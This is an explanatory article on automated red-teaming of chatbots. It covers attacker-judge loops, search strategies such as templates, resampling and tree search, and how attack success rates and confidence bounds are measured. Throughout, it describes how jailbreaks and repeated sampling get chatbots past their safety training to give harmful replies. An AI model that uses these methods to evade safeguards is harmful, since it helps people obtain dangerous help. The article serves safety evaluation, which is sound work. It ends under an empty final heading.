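# Search strategies for red-teaming chatbots: how automated attackers look for harmful replies and how their success is measured

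## How an automated red-teaming run works

Red-teaming means probing an AI model for harmful behaviour so that its developers can correct it. In automated red-teaming, a program holds test conversations with a chatbot, a judge grades the replies for harm, and the program uses the grades to decide what to send next.

Developers need such tests because a chatbot's refusals come from training examples, not a fixed rule. A language model that has only learned to continue text will continue harmful text too, so developers train it further. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 120 papers, describes the most basic method as further training on unsafe requests paired with refusals. The model must then generalize to requests that weren't in those examples, and it wrongly refuses some harmless questions that contain alarming words and answers some harmful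 ones.

Current systems still make the second mistake. *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes covert tests in which the agency used common AI platforms to produce workable attack plans. Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that the investigators got past the safeguards of four major platforms. Failure rates differ a great deal between models. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) give results from their own company, Scale AI, on 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) gave a violating answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two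 less than 1%.

When a model fails on fewer than 1% of harmful requests, testers can easily miss the failures. If it fails on one request in 200, a tester who sends 100 independently chosen requests has a 61% chance of seeing no failures. Fixed lists of test prompts also tend to find fewer failures in newer models. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a February 2024 test of whether chatbots wrongly abandon correct answers under pressure. Models released within a year of the test scored almost perfectly on it, but methods that adapted to those models still found failures of the same kind.

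Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that developers can use the failures they find as training examples or test cases. Training requires many such examples, and OpenAI built the attacker described in *GPT‑Red* (2026) partly because human testers could not produce enough of them. GPT‑Red looks for prompt injections (instructions planted in a web page or file to divert a model from its task) rather than harmful chat replies, but it uses the same method. It sends a message, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train its next model.

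### From human testers to programs

In 2022 most red-teamers were people. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe how Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on its models. A worker talked with a model for about four turns, and at each turn saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a failure, because a language model samples its replies at random and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The worker then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. A separate model also scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers used the lowest score in the conversation as the attack's result.

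The study compared three model sizes and four kinds of safety treatment. By the harmlessness score, larger models were harder to attack if they were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (training that rewards the replies people prefer), while the other kinds showed no trend with size. But by the workers' own ratings, none of the four kinds showed a clear trend.

In Ganguli and colleagues' study of manual red-teaming, roughly 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Some, who were paid per set of conversations, reused one sentence pattern with different words filled in, which is roughly what a template program does without paid workers. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. The researchers called manual red-teaming at this scale expensive and possibly slow.

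*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from DeepMind in which a language model, instead of a human worker, writes test questions. The chatbot answers them, and a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text) flags the bad answers. With a one-line instruction and no examples, the first model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the classifier flagged a reply. The strongest version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it repeatedly exploited one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

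Still, the programs found things that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases that Perez and colleagues listed as most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in an existing set of conversations by paid human adversaries. The researchers also let the two models talk for up to eight messages each, with the attacker's next message depending on everything said before. In the adversarial versions of this set-up, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, which is a good reason to test whole conversations. The dialogue version also contains nearly all of the loop that later work uses.

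### One turn of the loop

An automated red-teaming run has three components. The target is the chatbot under test. The attacker policy is the rule that picks the next message, given the conversation so far. The judge scores replies for harm and can be a person, a word list, a classifier or another language model. An episode is one test conversation, from its opening message to its last allowed turn.

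Before the episode starts, the tester sets a turn limit $T$, the maximum number of message-and-reply pairs, and a candidate budget $N$, the number of alternative messages the attacker may try at each turn. Many set-ups also give the attacker a goal, a description of the unsafe content it has to elicit, as in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025).

1. The attacker takes in the history $h_t = (a_1, y_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$, which holds every earlier message $a$ and reply $y$. At the first turn the history is empty, apart from any goal or opening scenario.
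2. It draws up to $N$ candidate messages from its policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, a probability distribution over possible next messages given the history.
3. The program sends each candidate to the target separately, always on top of the same history, and collects a reply $y_t$ to each.
4. The judge gives each reply a severity $r_t = J(h_t, a_t, y_t)$, for example from 0 (safe) to 3 (severely unsafe).
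5. A selection rule decides which message and reply join the record, and the extended record becomes $h_{t+1}$. Greedy selection, the simplest rule, keeps only the highest-scoring pair.

$J$ takes the history as input because a reply can be harmless by itself but harmful in context. Perez and colleagues found that classifiers had poor accuracy when they ignored the earlier dialogue. The episode stops at turn $T$, or sooner if the judge classifies the attack as successful. Its result is usually the score of the worst reply, $\max_t r_t$. Similarly, Ganguli and colleagues kept the lowest harmlessness score from each conversation.

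In a harmless example with $N = 2$ and $T = 2$, a bookshop's chatbot must not give away the ending of a detective novel, and a spoiler stands in for harm. The judge scores a reply 0 if it gives no hint of the ending, 1 if it gives a hint, 2 if it names the thief and 3 if it explains the whole plot.

At turn 1, one candidate question is whether the novel suits a long train journey. The chatbot recommends it, and the judge gives the reply a severity of 0. The other candidate question is which character is the most memorable. The chatbot picks the doctor and adds that readers see her differently by the last page. The judge scores this reply as a hint, so greedy selection keeps this question as $a_1$ and the reply as $y_1$, with $r_1 = 1$.

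At turn 2 the history is $h_2 = (a_1, y_1)$. One candidate is a request for similar novels, which scores 0. The other is a question about why readers change their minds about the doctor. The chatbot answers that the doctor stole the necklace, so $r_2 = 2$. The episode ends at the turn limit with a worst severity of 2.

The successful message makes sense only after the first reply, so a fixed list of opening questions would not have contained it. The target produced four replies, two of which remain in the record. The conversation about the train journey stopped after one turn, and nobody knows whether continuing it would have led to a worse spoiler.

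### Why this is a search problem

Greedy selection leaves most possible conversations unexplored, as it did with that abandoned one. With $N$ candidates at every turn, an episode of $T$ turns can take $N^T$ different courses, even if the target always gives the same answer to the same message. Four candidates per turn make 64 possible conversations over three turns and more than a million over ten. Greedy selection looks at only $N \times T$ replies, or 40 in the ten-turn case. The four candidates are also a tiny sample of the messages someone could write.

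Lin and colleagues treat automated red-teaming as search and divide every method into a state space, a search goal and a search operation. The state space is the set of things the program can explore. In most of the methods they surveyed, a state is a single prompt or a string added to the end of one. In a conversation, the state is the whole history. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) formalizes this by treating the audit as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the attacker's next message, the target's random reply moves the process to a new state, and the judge's score is the reward.

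The search goal is the result the program looks for. A direct goal is a reply that the judge counts as harmful. A proxy goal is something quicker to check that often accompanies harm, such as a cooperative opening to the reply. Proxies narrow the search and speed it up, but Lin and colleagues warn that one common proxy, the complexity of the prompt, tracks success considerably better in some models than in others. With a direct goal, a program that maximises the judge's score will also exploit the judge's mistakes.

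Testers must also decide how broadly to state the goal. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a fixed list of specific forbidden requests with a set of policies that each describe a category of harm. A developer can train a model to refuse everything on the list, and a better score may then show only that the model has memorised the list. Policies give the search more room to find failures that nobody foresaw. They also let it continue for longer, and the number of successes may grow with the computing power used, so Hu and colleagues fix the computational budget before they compare methods.

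The main families of attacker differ most in their search operation, which is how the program gets from one state to the next. Fixed-template attackers try several messages from a ready-made stock and keep the best. Rule-based attackers choose the kind of message based on the kind of reply the chatbot has just given. Beam search and tree search keep several partial conversations open, extend each one and drop the weakest. Bandits choose among kinds of message based on how well each kind has scored so far. Trained attackers are language models whose weights the tester has adjusted to make high-scoring messages more likely.

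None of these operations covers the whole space, so a run can miss harmful replies. If no test case draws one, Perez and colleagues count that as evidence of low risk on the kind of cases tested. It provides little evidence about messages that the attacker would never have written. According to Lin and colleagues, automated search is generally systematic and easy to scale up, but its attacks are often less varied than those that people invent.

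### Black-box and white-box access

Everything in the loop so far needs only black-box access. The attacker can send messages to the target and read its replies, as any customer could, but cannot see its internals. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and architecture, and sometimes its training data. With the parameters, a program can calculate how small changes to a prompt would shift the probability of a particular reply, then edit the prompt accordingly. These methods often produce strings that no person would type. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed questions because these better represent the failures ordinary users may run into. They designed their method to work without access to the target's parameters.

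An attack can also combine the two kinds of access. Jao and Lampinen's attacker sends the target ordinary messages, but their program chooses which branches of the conversation to keep by reading the target's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. Developers can do this with their own models, and anyone can do it with an open-weight model, such as the Google Gemma models Jao and Lampinen used. An outsider testing a closed chatbot sees only its replies, so choosing which conversations to continue depends on how well a person or program can grade those replies.

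## Severity scores, concern rates and success rates

On the judge's 0–3 severity scale, a score of 1 means a mild or borderline concern and a score of 2 means a clearly unsafe reply. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, instead grades AI agents on seven levels, according to whether their actions can be undone, reach another party or give them more access. With one of the defences tested, the attack success rate was zero on the usual yes-or-no measure, but an agent still leaked information to an outside party.

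A test run produces one score for every turn of every episode, and testers boil these down to a few figures. Write $r_{i,t}$ for the score at turn $t$ of episode $i$, and $M_i = \max_t r_{i,t}$ for the worst score in that episode. For $n$ episodes of $T$ turns each:

- Average turn severity is the mean of all the scores, $\frac{1}{nT}\sum_i \sum_t r_{i,t}$.
- Average maximum severity is the mean of the worst scores, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i M_i$.
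- The mild-concern rate is the share of episodes with $M_i \geq 1$.
- The strict success rate is the share of episodes with $M_i \geq 2$.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test goals for which the judge counts the attack as successful, under a stated rule for combining attempts.

### One table, several rankings

Suppose the bookshop's chatbot must now protect the endings of five novels, and two attackers, A and B, each get two three-turn episodes per novel. The judge uses the same spoiler scale as before, giving 1 for a hint, 2 for naming the thief and 3 for revealing the whole plot.

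| Novel | A, episode 1 | A, episode 2 | B, episode 1 | B, episode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |

These scores give the following results. The three ASR rows count an episode as a success if its worst score is at least 2.

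| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average turn severity | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Average maximum severity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mild-concern rate | 80% | 40% |
| Strict success rate | 20% | 40% |
| ASR, first episode only | 20% | 40% |
| ASR, at least one of two episodes | 20% | 80% |
| ASR, both episodes | 20% | 0% |

A's success rate is twice B's with the threshold at 1, but half B's with the threshold at 2. This is because A gets hints about every novel but rarely anything more, while B usually gets nothing but occasionally gets the whole plot. Which attacker is better depends on whether the bookshop considers hints a problem.

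Averaging the maximum severity of each episode gives A and B the same score, 1.0. On a 0–3 scale, this average equals the mild-concern rate plus the strict success rate plus the share of episodes that reach 3, which is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 for A and 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 for B. They tie because the average treats the step from no hint to a hint as being as bad as the step from naming the thief to explaining the plot.

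Average turn severity has a different weakness, since it depends on episode length. Adding two harmless turns to every episode would lower A's figure from 0.50 to 0.30 without making any of its spoilers less serious. Measures based on the worst reply have the opposite bias, because an extra turn can raise them but never lower them.

In real tests, too, the success rate can depend on the threshold. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,040 replies from two Meta models released in 2023 and 2024, and had a language model grade them from 1 to 5. The ASR was 4.6% when grades of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only grades of 5 did, as in some published work. With a second judge, which graded from 0 to 10, the ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff they tried, because most of the grades were at one end of the scale or the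 other. Testers can find out how much their own judge's results depend on the cutoff by reporting the rate at more than one.

Most published figures come without such a check. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an ASR, while only 21 reported a harm score. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

### Combining several attempts

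In the invented example, B's ASR is 40%, 80% or 0% with the same scores and threshold, depending only on the rule for combining the two episodes about each novel. Despite its name, the ASR is a share of goals rather than attacks, so someone has to decide how many attempts each goal gets and how many of them must succeed for the goal to count.

The one-shot rate gives each goal a single attempt. The best-of-$K$ rate gives it $K$ attempts and counts the goal as met if any of them succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then one attempt fails with probability $1-p$ and all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. This leaves

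$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% with 90 attempts, even though each attempt is no more effective. With 392 attempts, it reaches 98%.

The formula applies to one goal at a time and gives wrong results when used with the average one-shot rate of a whole test set. If that average is 1%, every goal could have a 1% chance of success, in which case 392 attempts at each goal would achieve nearly all of them. But the average would also be 1% if one goal in a hundred always succeeded and the rest never did, and 392 attempts at each would then still achieve only 1% of the goals. Most test sets lie between these extremes.

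Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread of success chances across goals with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $K$ they derive

$$\text{ASR}_K \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, K^{-\alpha},$$

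where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The share of goals that remain unmet shrinks as a power of $K$, much more slowly than the exponential $(1-p)^K$. In one of their simulations $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 4, which corresponds to an average one-shot rate of 9%. The simple formula would turn 9% into a best-of-50 rate of 99%. The Beta version gives about 65%.

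They tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two chatbots and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The usual method, which estimates each request's chance separately and applies the simple formula to it, was off by 12 points. It tends to underestimate the rate because a request that never succeeded in 100 attempts gets an estimated chance of zero.

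An attack that does better on a single attempt can do worse over many, because success chances are spread out differently for different attacks. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, Feng and colleagues found that random surface changes to a request had a lower one-shot success rate than a trained attacker. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had met 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. Nguyen and colleagues also found a reversal on Vicuna, an open-weight model from 2023. An attack that keeps rephrasing the request led one that uses a fixed fictional frame by 32 points when the rephrasing attack could collect up to 25 replies per request and the other only one. When each could collect five, the rephrasing attack trailed by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues had also cut the rephrasing attack from five parallel searches to one, which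 may account for some of the change.

A tester who wants reliable attacks can require repeated success instead. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, count a prompt as successful only if the judge returns a verdict of harmful in all $k$ evaluations. If each evaluation independently comes out harmful with probability $p$, the prompt succeeds with probability $p^k$. At $p = 0.5$ and ten evaluations, this is about 0.1%, whereas the best-of-ten rule gives 99.9%. In their tests, moving from one evaluation to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. They used only ten prompts, and the whole drop came from randomness in the judge, so the figures are better evidence about the measure than about any chatbot.

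Attacks often have several variants, such as different templates, so researchers must also choose how to summarize results across them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the ASR of the best variant, the mean ASR over all variants, and union coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeds. A developer needs union coverage to decide what to fix. If two templates each work on half of the prompts, the best ASR and the mean ASR are both 50%, but union coverage is 50% if they work on the same half and 100% if they work on opposite halves.

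### When two success rates are comparable

Because so many rules are in use, the ASRs reported in two papers can measure quite different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that together justify a comparison. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must actually measure its quantity (measurement validity). The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample can't fix.

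Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. The paper reported attack success rates (ASRs) of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for GCG, a white-box attack that optimises a string of characters added to the request. It tested both on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 Meta model. The new method sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one for the judge. GCG ran 500 rounds of optimisation but submitted only one reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, a request would count as a success about 98% of the time with 392 replies and 1% of the time with one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer match would have credited GCG if any of 392 strings from its 500 rounds had worked.

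The 2023 paper attributed its high rate to the choice of sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which grows much larger over 49 tries. If a request's chance of success rises from 0% to 5% per reply, its chance of succeeding at least once in 49 replies rises from 0% to 92%.

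This suggested an attack that simply sends the original request, unchanged, repeatedly. The researchers tried it on Llama 2 7B Chat with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods. With 50 tries per request at a temperature of 2.0, the ASR was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had reached 0.88 on that model with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 0.6. The earlier comparison had included unchanged requests as a baseline, but with only one try each, which gave an ASR of 0.31.

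The result shows that most of the apparent advantage over the baseline could come from the extra tries, so anyone who reports a best-of-$K$ rate for a new attack should report the same rate for plain resampling. The result doesn't quite show that resampling matches the best attack, because the two studies used different judges and a temperature of 2.0 is twice the highest that the 2023 paper tried.

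Even when two studies use the same rule, measurement validity can fail because of the requests or the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "political activities" requests in the same set of 160, all supposedly violations of OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that compliance would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. Several requests only asked whether the chatbot was able to do something. The earlier comparison had reported an ASR above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as evidence of a weakness. A judge that makes more mistakes on one chatbot's replies than on another's can also give equally safe chatbots different scores.

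Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar problem. If the requests in one category are easier to comply with than those in another, the attack success rates will differ even if the chatbot is equally careful about both. This is like giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

### Weighting failures by severity

An ASR counts a vague harmful reply and detailed instructions as one success each. Several measures instead weight failures by severity, including a fully worked-out one from finance. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested nine open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters on 989 requests about fraud, market abuse and similar misconduct.

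Three language-model judges label each reply as a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal with lawful, general guidance) or a harmful disclosure. For the ASR, a reply is a success if at least two judges choose harmful disclosure. The risk-adjusted harm score (RAHS) starts from the same labels and gives reply $i$ the score

$$s_i = \alpha\, p_i^{\text{SA}} - (1-\alpha)\, p_i^{\text{HD}}\, \bar{w}_i\, (1 - \gamma \bar{d}_i) - \lambda \tilde{H}_i .$$

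Here $p_i^{\text{SA}}$ is the share of judges who chose "safe alternative", and $p_i^{\text{HD}}$ is the share who chose "harmful disclosure". The weight $\bar{w}_i$ is the average severity rating from the judges who saw harm, where low counts as 1/3, medium as 2/3 and high as 1. The term $\bar{d}_i$ is the share of judges who noticed a legal or ethical disclaimer, and $\tilde{H}_i$ measures disagreement, from 0 when all three judges agree to 1 when each picks a different label. The researchers set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The RAHS is the average of $s_i$ over all replies, and higher is better.

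Suppose two of three judges see a harmful disclosure, which one rates medium and the other high, while the third sees a safe alternative. One of the three also notices a disclaimer. Then $\bar{w}_i$ is 5/6, the disclaimer reduces the penalty by about 7%, and $s_i$ is −0.15. If all three had seen a high-severity disclosure with no disclaimer, $s_i$ would have been −0.5. Both replies count fully towards the ASR. A plain refusal scores 0 and a unanimous safe alternative scores 0.5, so a chatbot also scores higher for being helpful when it declines.

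If a chatbot resisted a request, an attacker model rewrote the request using the judges' feedback and tried again, for up to four more rounds. The table gives the ASR and then the RAHS for four of the nine models.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 53.3%, −0.211 | 76.3%, −0.223 | 89.0%, −0.251 | 93.8%, −0.263 | 95.9%, −0.266 |
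| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4%, −0.248 | 65.0%, −0.255 | 72.2%, −0.263 | 76.6%, −0.267 | 80.1%, −0.271 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5%, −0.309 | 95.9%, −0.327 | 98.2%, −0.334 | 99.1%, −0.337 | 99.5%, −0.338 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 91.7%, −0.339 | 95.5%, −0.351 | 97.1%, −0.357 | 98.0%, −0.361 | 98.6%, −0.363 |

By the fifth round, Nemotron-3-Nano and Olmo-3 have nearly the same ASR, at 96% and 99%, but their RAHS still differs, at −0.266 and −0.363. The best argument for a weighted measure is that it can distinguish models even when nearly every attack succeeds.

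Dimino and colleagues also conclude that failures became more severe over the rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only requests that had not yet succeeded went on to another round, so the ASR could not fall. The RAHS averages over all requests, so it falls when more of them succeed, even if the new failures are no worse than the old ones. If unsuccessful requests contribute roughly nothing, Nemotron-3-Nano's score per success is −0.40 in the first round and −0.28 in the fifth. Its later failures were apparently milder, or the judges agreed about them less. Olmo-3's score per success stays at about −0.37 throughout. To find out whether failures are getting worse, testers should report the average severity of the failures alone, alongside the success rate.

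### What a finding of no failures shows

An attacker that runs 20 episodes without a single score of 2 or more has a strict success rate of 0%. The true rate could still be well above zero. If it is $p$ per episode, then $n$ independent episodes all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

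For $n = 20$ this is 13.9%. A chatbot that fails in 14% of episodes would still get through 20 episodes without failing about 5% of the time. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same bound, 0.1391, for a different kind of AI test with zero events in 20 trials, and limits the claim to the kinds of cases it sampled.

A quick approximation is $3/n$, which gives 15%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against reading zero events as zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It also cites work in emergency medicine that recommends the exact calculation for rare events, because the standard normal approximation can fail. When no events are observed, that approximation gives a margin of error of zero.

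Small positive counts are almost as uncertain. Attackers A and B had strict success rates of 2 in 10 and 4 in 10. Even if each attacker's ten episodes were independent, the exact 95% intervals would run from 3% to 56% for A and from 12% to 74% for B, so we can't conclude that B is better.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many prompts without a failure are needed to support a safety claim. If a chatbot fails on 1% of prompts, 299 independent prompts are enough to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. At a failure rate of 0.1% it takes 2,995, and at 0.01% about 30,000. Comparing two chatbots takes more prompts at similar failure rates. If one fails on 1% of prompts and the other fails half as often, it takes about 3,700 prompts for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

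Kaur doesn't dismiss clean results. If two chatbots fail on 1% and 0.5% of prompts, the safer one is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. A test set of a few hundred prompts can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, which include many of the worst.

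This arithmetic assumes independent trials, which are easy to miscount when the attacker adapts. Twenty episodes with four candidates at each of three turns produce 240 replies. Putting 240 into the formula would give an upper bound of 1.2%, but each message depends on earlier replies, so the replies aren't independent. Kaur treats a whole adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many messages it contains. By that standard, the 20 episodes count as 20 trials only if the attacker starts each one afresh. If it carries lessons from one episode to the next, they are arguably one campaign and count as a single trial.

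Similar prompts also reduce the effective sample size. If a test set consists of families of ten near-copies, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by $1 + (10-1) \times 0.1 = 1.9$. The 520 prompts then give about as much information as 274 independent ones. Published figures also depend on whether they count prompts or replies. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which is what users would experience.

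The upper bound also applies only to the kind of conversation tested. Without some assumption linking test prompts to real use, a test that finds no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in deployment, because all the failures could occur in conversations that the test almost never samples. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary traffic, and real attacks may look more like the test prompts.

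Finally, the 14% bound applies to only one attacker. Suppose an attacker would succeed in 90% of campaigns against an unsafe chatbot and in 10% against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the chatbot is acceptable by nine. If the success rates were 90% and 85%, the factor would be only 1.5, and if the attacker would never succeed against either chatbot, a failed campaign would be no evidence. A high ASR alone doesn't distinguish between the first two attackers. Kaur therefore recommends first measuring how often the attacker succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous capability.

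## Fixed templates and repeated sampling

The simplest automated attackers write their messages without using anything the chatbot has said. There are five common kinds:

- **Single fixed prompt:** the attacker sends each request once, either as it stands or inside a template, a ready-made text with a gap for the request.
- **Template list:** the attacker puts every request into each of several templates.
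- **Random combination:** the attacker draws a request and some framings (ways of presenting a request) from large collections, and a language model turns them into one message.
- **Random small changes:** the attacker sends many copies of a request, each with different surface alterations that leave it readable.
- **Resampling:** the attacker sends the same message again and again and relies on the randomness of the replies.

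In the bookshop example, a template could be "Which character changes most in [title]?", where the gap is filled with the name of a novel. Four such templates and five novels make 20 messages, and the tester can write them all out before the run begins.

### Templates and resampling in practice

Well-known templates now rarely work against the best-defended chatbots. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried six fixed ways of disguising or reframing each of 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five language models judged the reply harmful. This left 80 successes against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (0.17% of attempts) and 17 against its Fable 5 (0.04%). The six templates together therefore succeeded on at most about 1.0% and 0.2% of the requests, while a tree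 search that adapted to the replies succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0%.

A single message can still do well if its framing suits the model. In the same study, an attacker model rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing any replies. The rewrites worked for 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against the newer Fable 5.1. The tree search reached only 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

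Some testers look for one template that works on almost any request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a search guided by experts found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a random search did. Neither search found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Resampling needs no template. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model. With one reply per request, none succeeded according to any of three judges. With 100 replies per request, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the success rate was 50% according to a language-model judge. It was 100% according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, which also counts incoherent and unrelated replies as successes.

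*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing with a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and recommends at least three replies per prompt. Three replies are enough to show how a chatbot usually responds, but not to find rare failures.

A tester with a limited number of replies can spend them on new versions of a request or on more replies to the same version. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, treats these as two separate budgets, with $N$ versions and $M$ replies to each:

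$$\text{ASR}(N, M) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[1 - \left(\mathbb{E}_a\left[(1-p_{b,a})^M\right]\right)^N\right].$$

Here $p_{b,a}$ is the chance that a reply to version $a$ of request $b$ is harmful. The inner average is over versions and the outer average is over requests. Suppose one version in ten always gets a harmful reply and the others never do. Sampling ten replies to one randomly chosen version then produces at least one harmful reply 10% of the time, while sampling one reply to each of ten independently chosen versions does so 65% of the time.

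For the same number of replies, using a new version of the message each time is never worse on average than sampling several replies to the same version. Repeated sampling can only be better if it takes less computation per reply, for instance because the target has to process the message just once. Biroli finds that attacks with more than one reply per version can use less computation.

### Three meanings of "best of N"

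Researchers use "best of N" for a selection rule, an attack and a measure:

- **Greedy selection**, the rule from the bookshop example, keeps the best of $N$ messages at each turn of a conversation.
- **Best-of-N jailbreaking** is an attack from December 2024. It sends up to $N$ randomly changed copies of one request, each in a new conversation, and stops at the first harmful reply.
- **The best-of-$K$ rate** is a measure, which testers can compute for any attacker.

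In a single-turn test, greedy selection hardly differs from repeated sampling, because the highest-scoring of $N$ replies is harmful exactly when at least one of them is. The difference matters over several turns, since the reply that greedy selection keeps becomes part of the target's input on the next turn.

A greedy template attacker runs the loop from the first section. At each turn it draws $N$ templates, fills in the gaps, sends each message with the same conversation history and keeps the highest-scoring pair, breaking ties at random. Over $T$ turns, this takes $N \times T$ target replies and the same number of judgements. With $N = 4$ and $T = 3$, the target produces 12 replies, of which the attacker keeps three. The four candidates at each turn can run in parallel, but each turn must wait for the previous one.

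Counting replies understates the computation long conversations require, because the target also has to process the history. If every message-and-reply pair is equally long, each candidate involves one pair at turn 1, two at turn 2 and three at turn 3. Three turns with four candidates each therefore involve 24 pairs, compared with 12 pairs for 12 one-turn attempts. Storing the processed history between turns avoids much of this extra computation.

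Greedy selection also works only when the candidates' scores differ. If each of the four candidates independently has a 10% chance of scoring above 0, all score 0 on 66% of turns, and the attacker then chooses at random.

### How success grows with the number of samples

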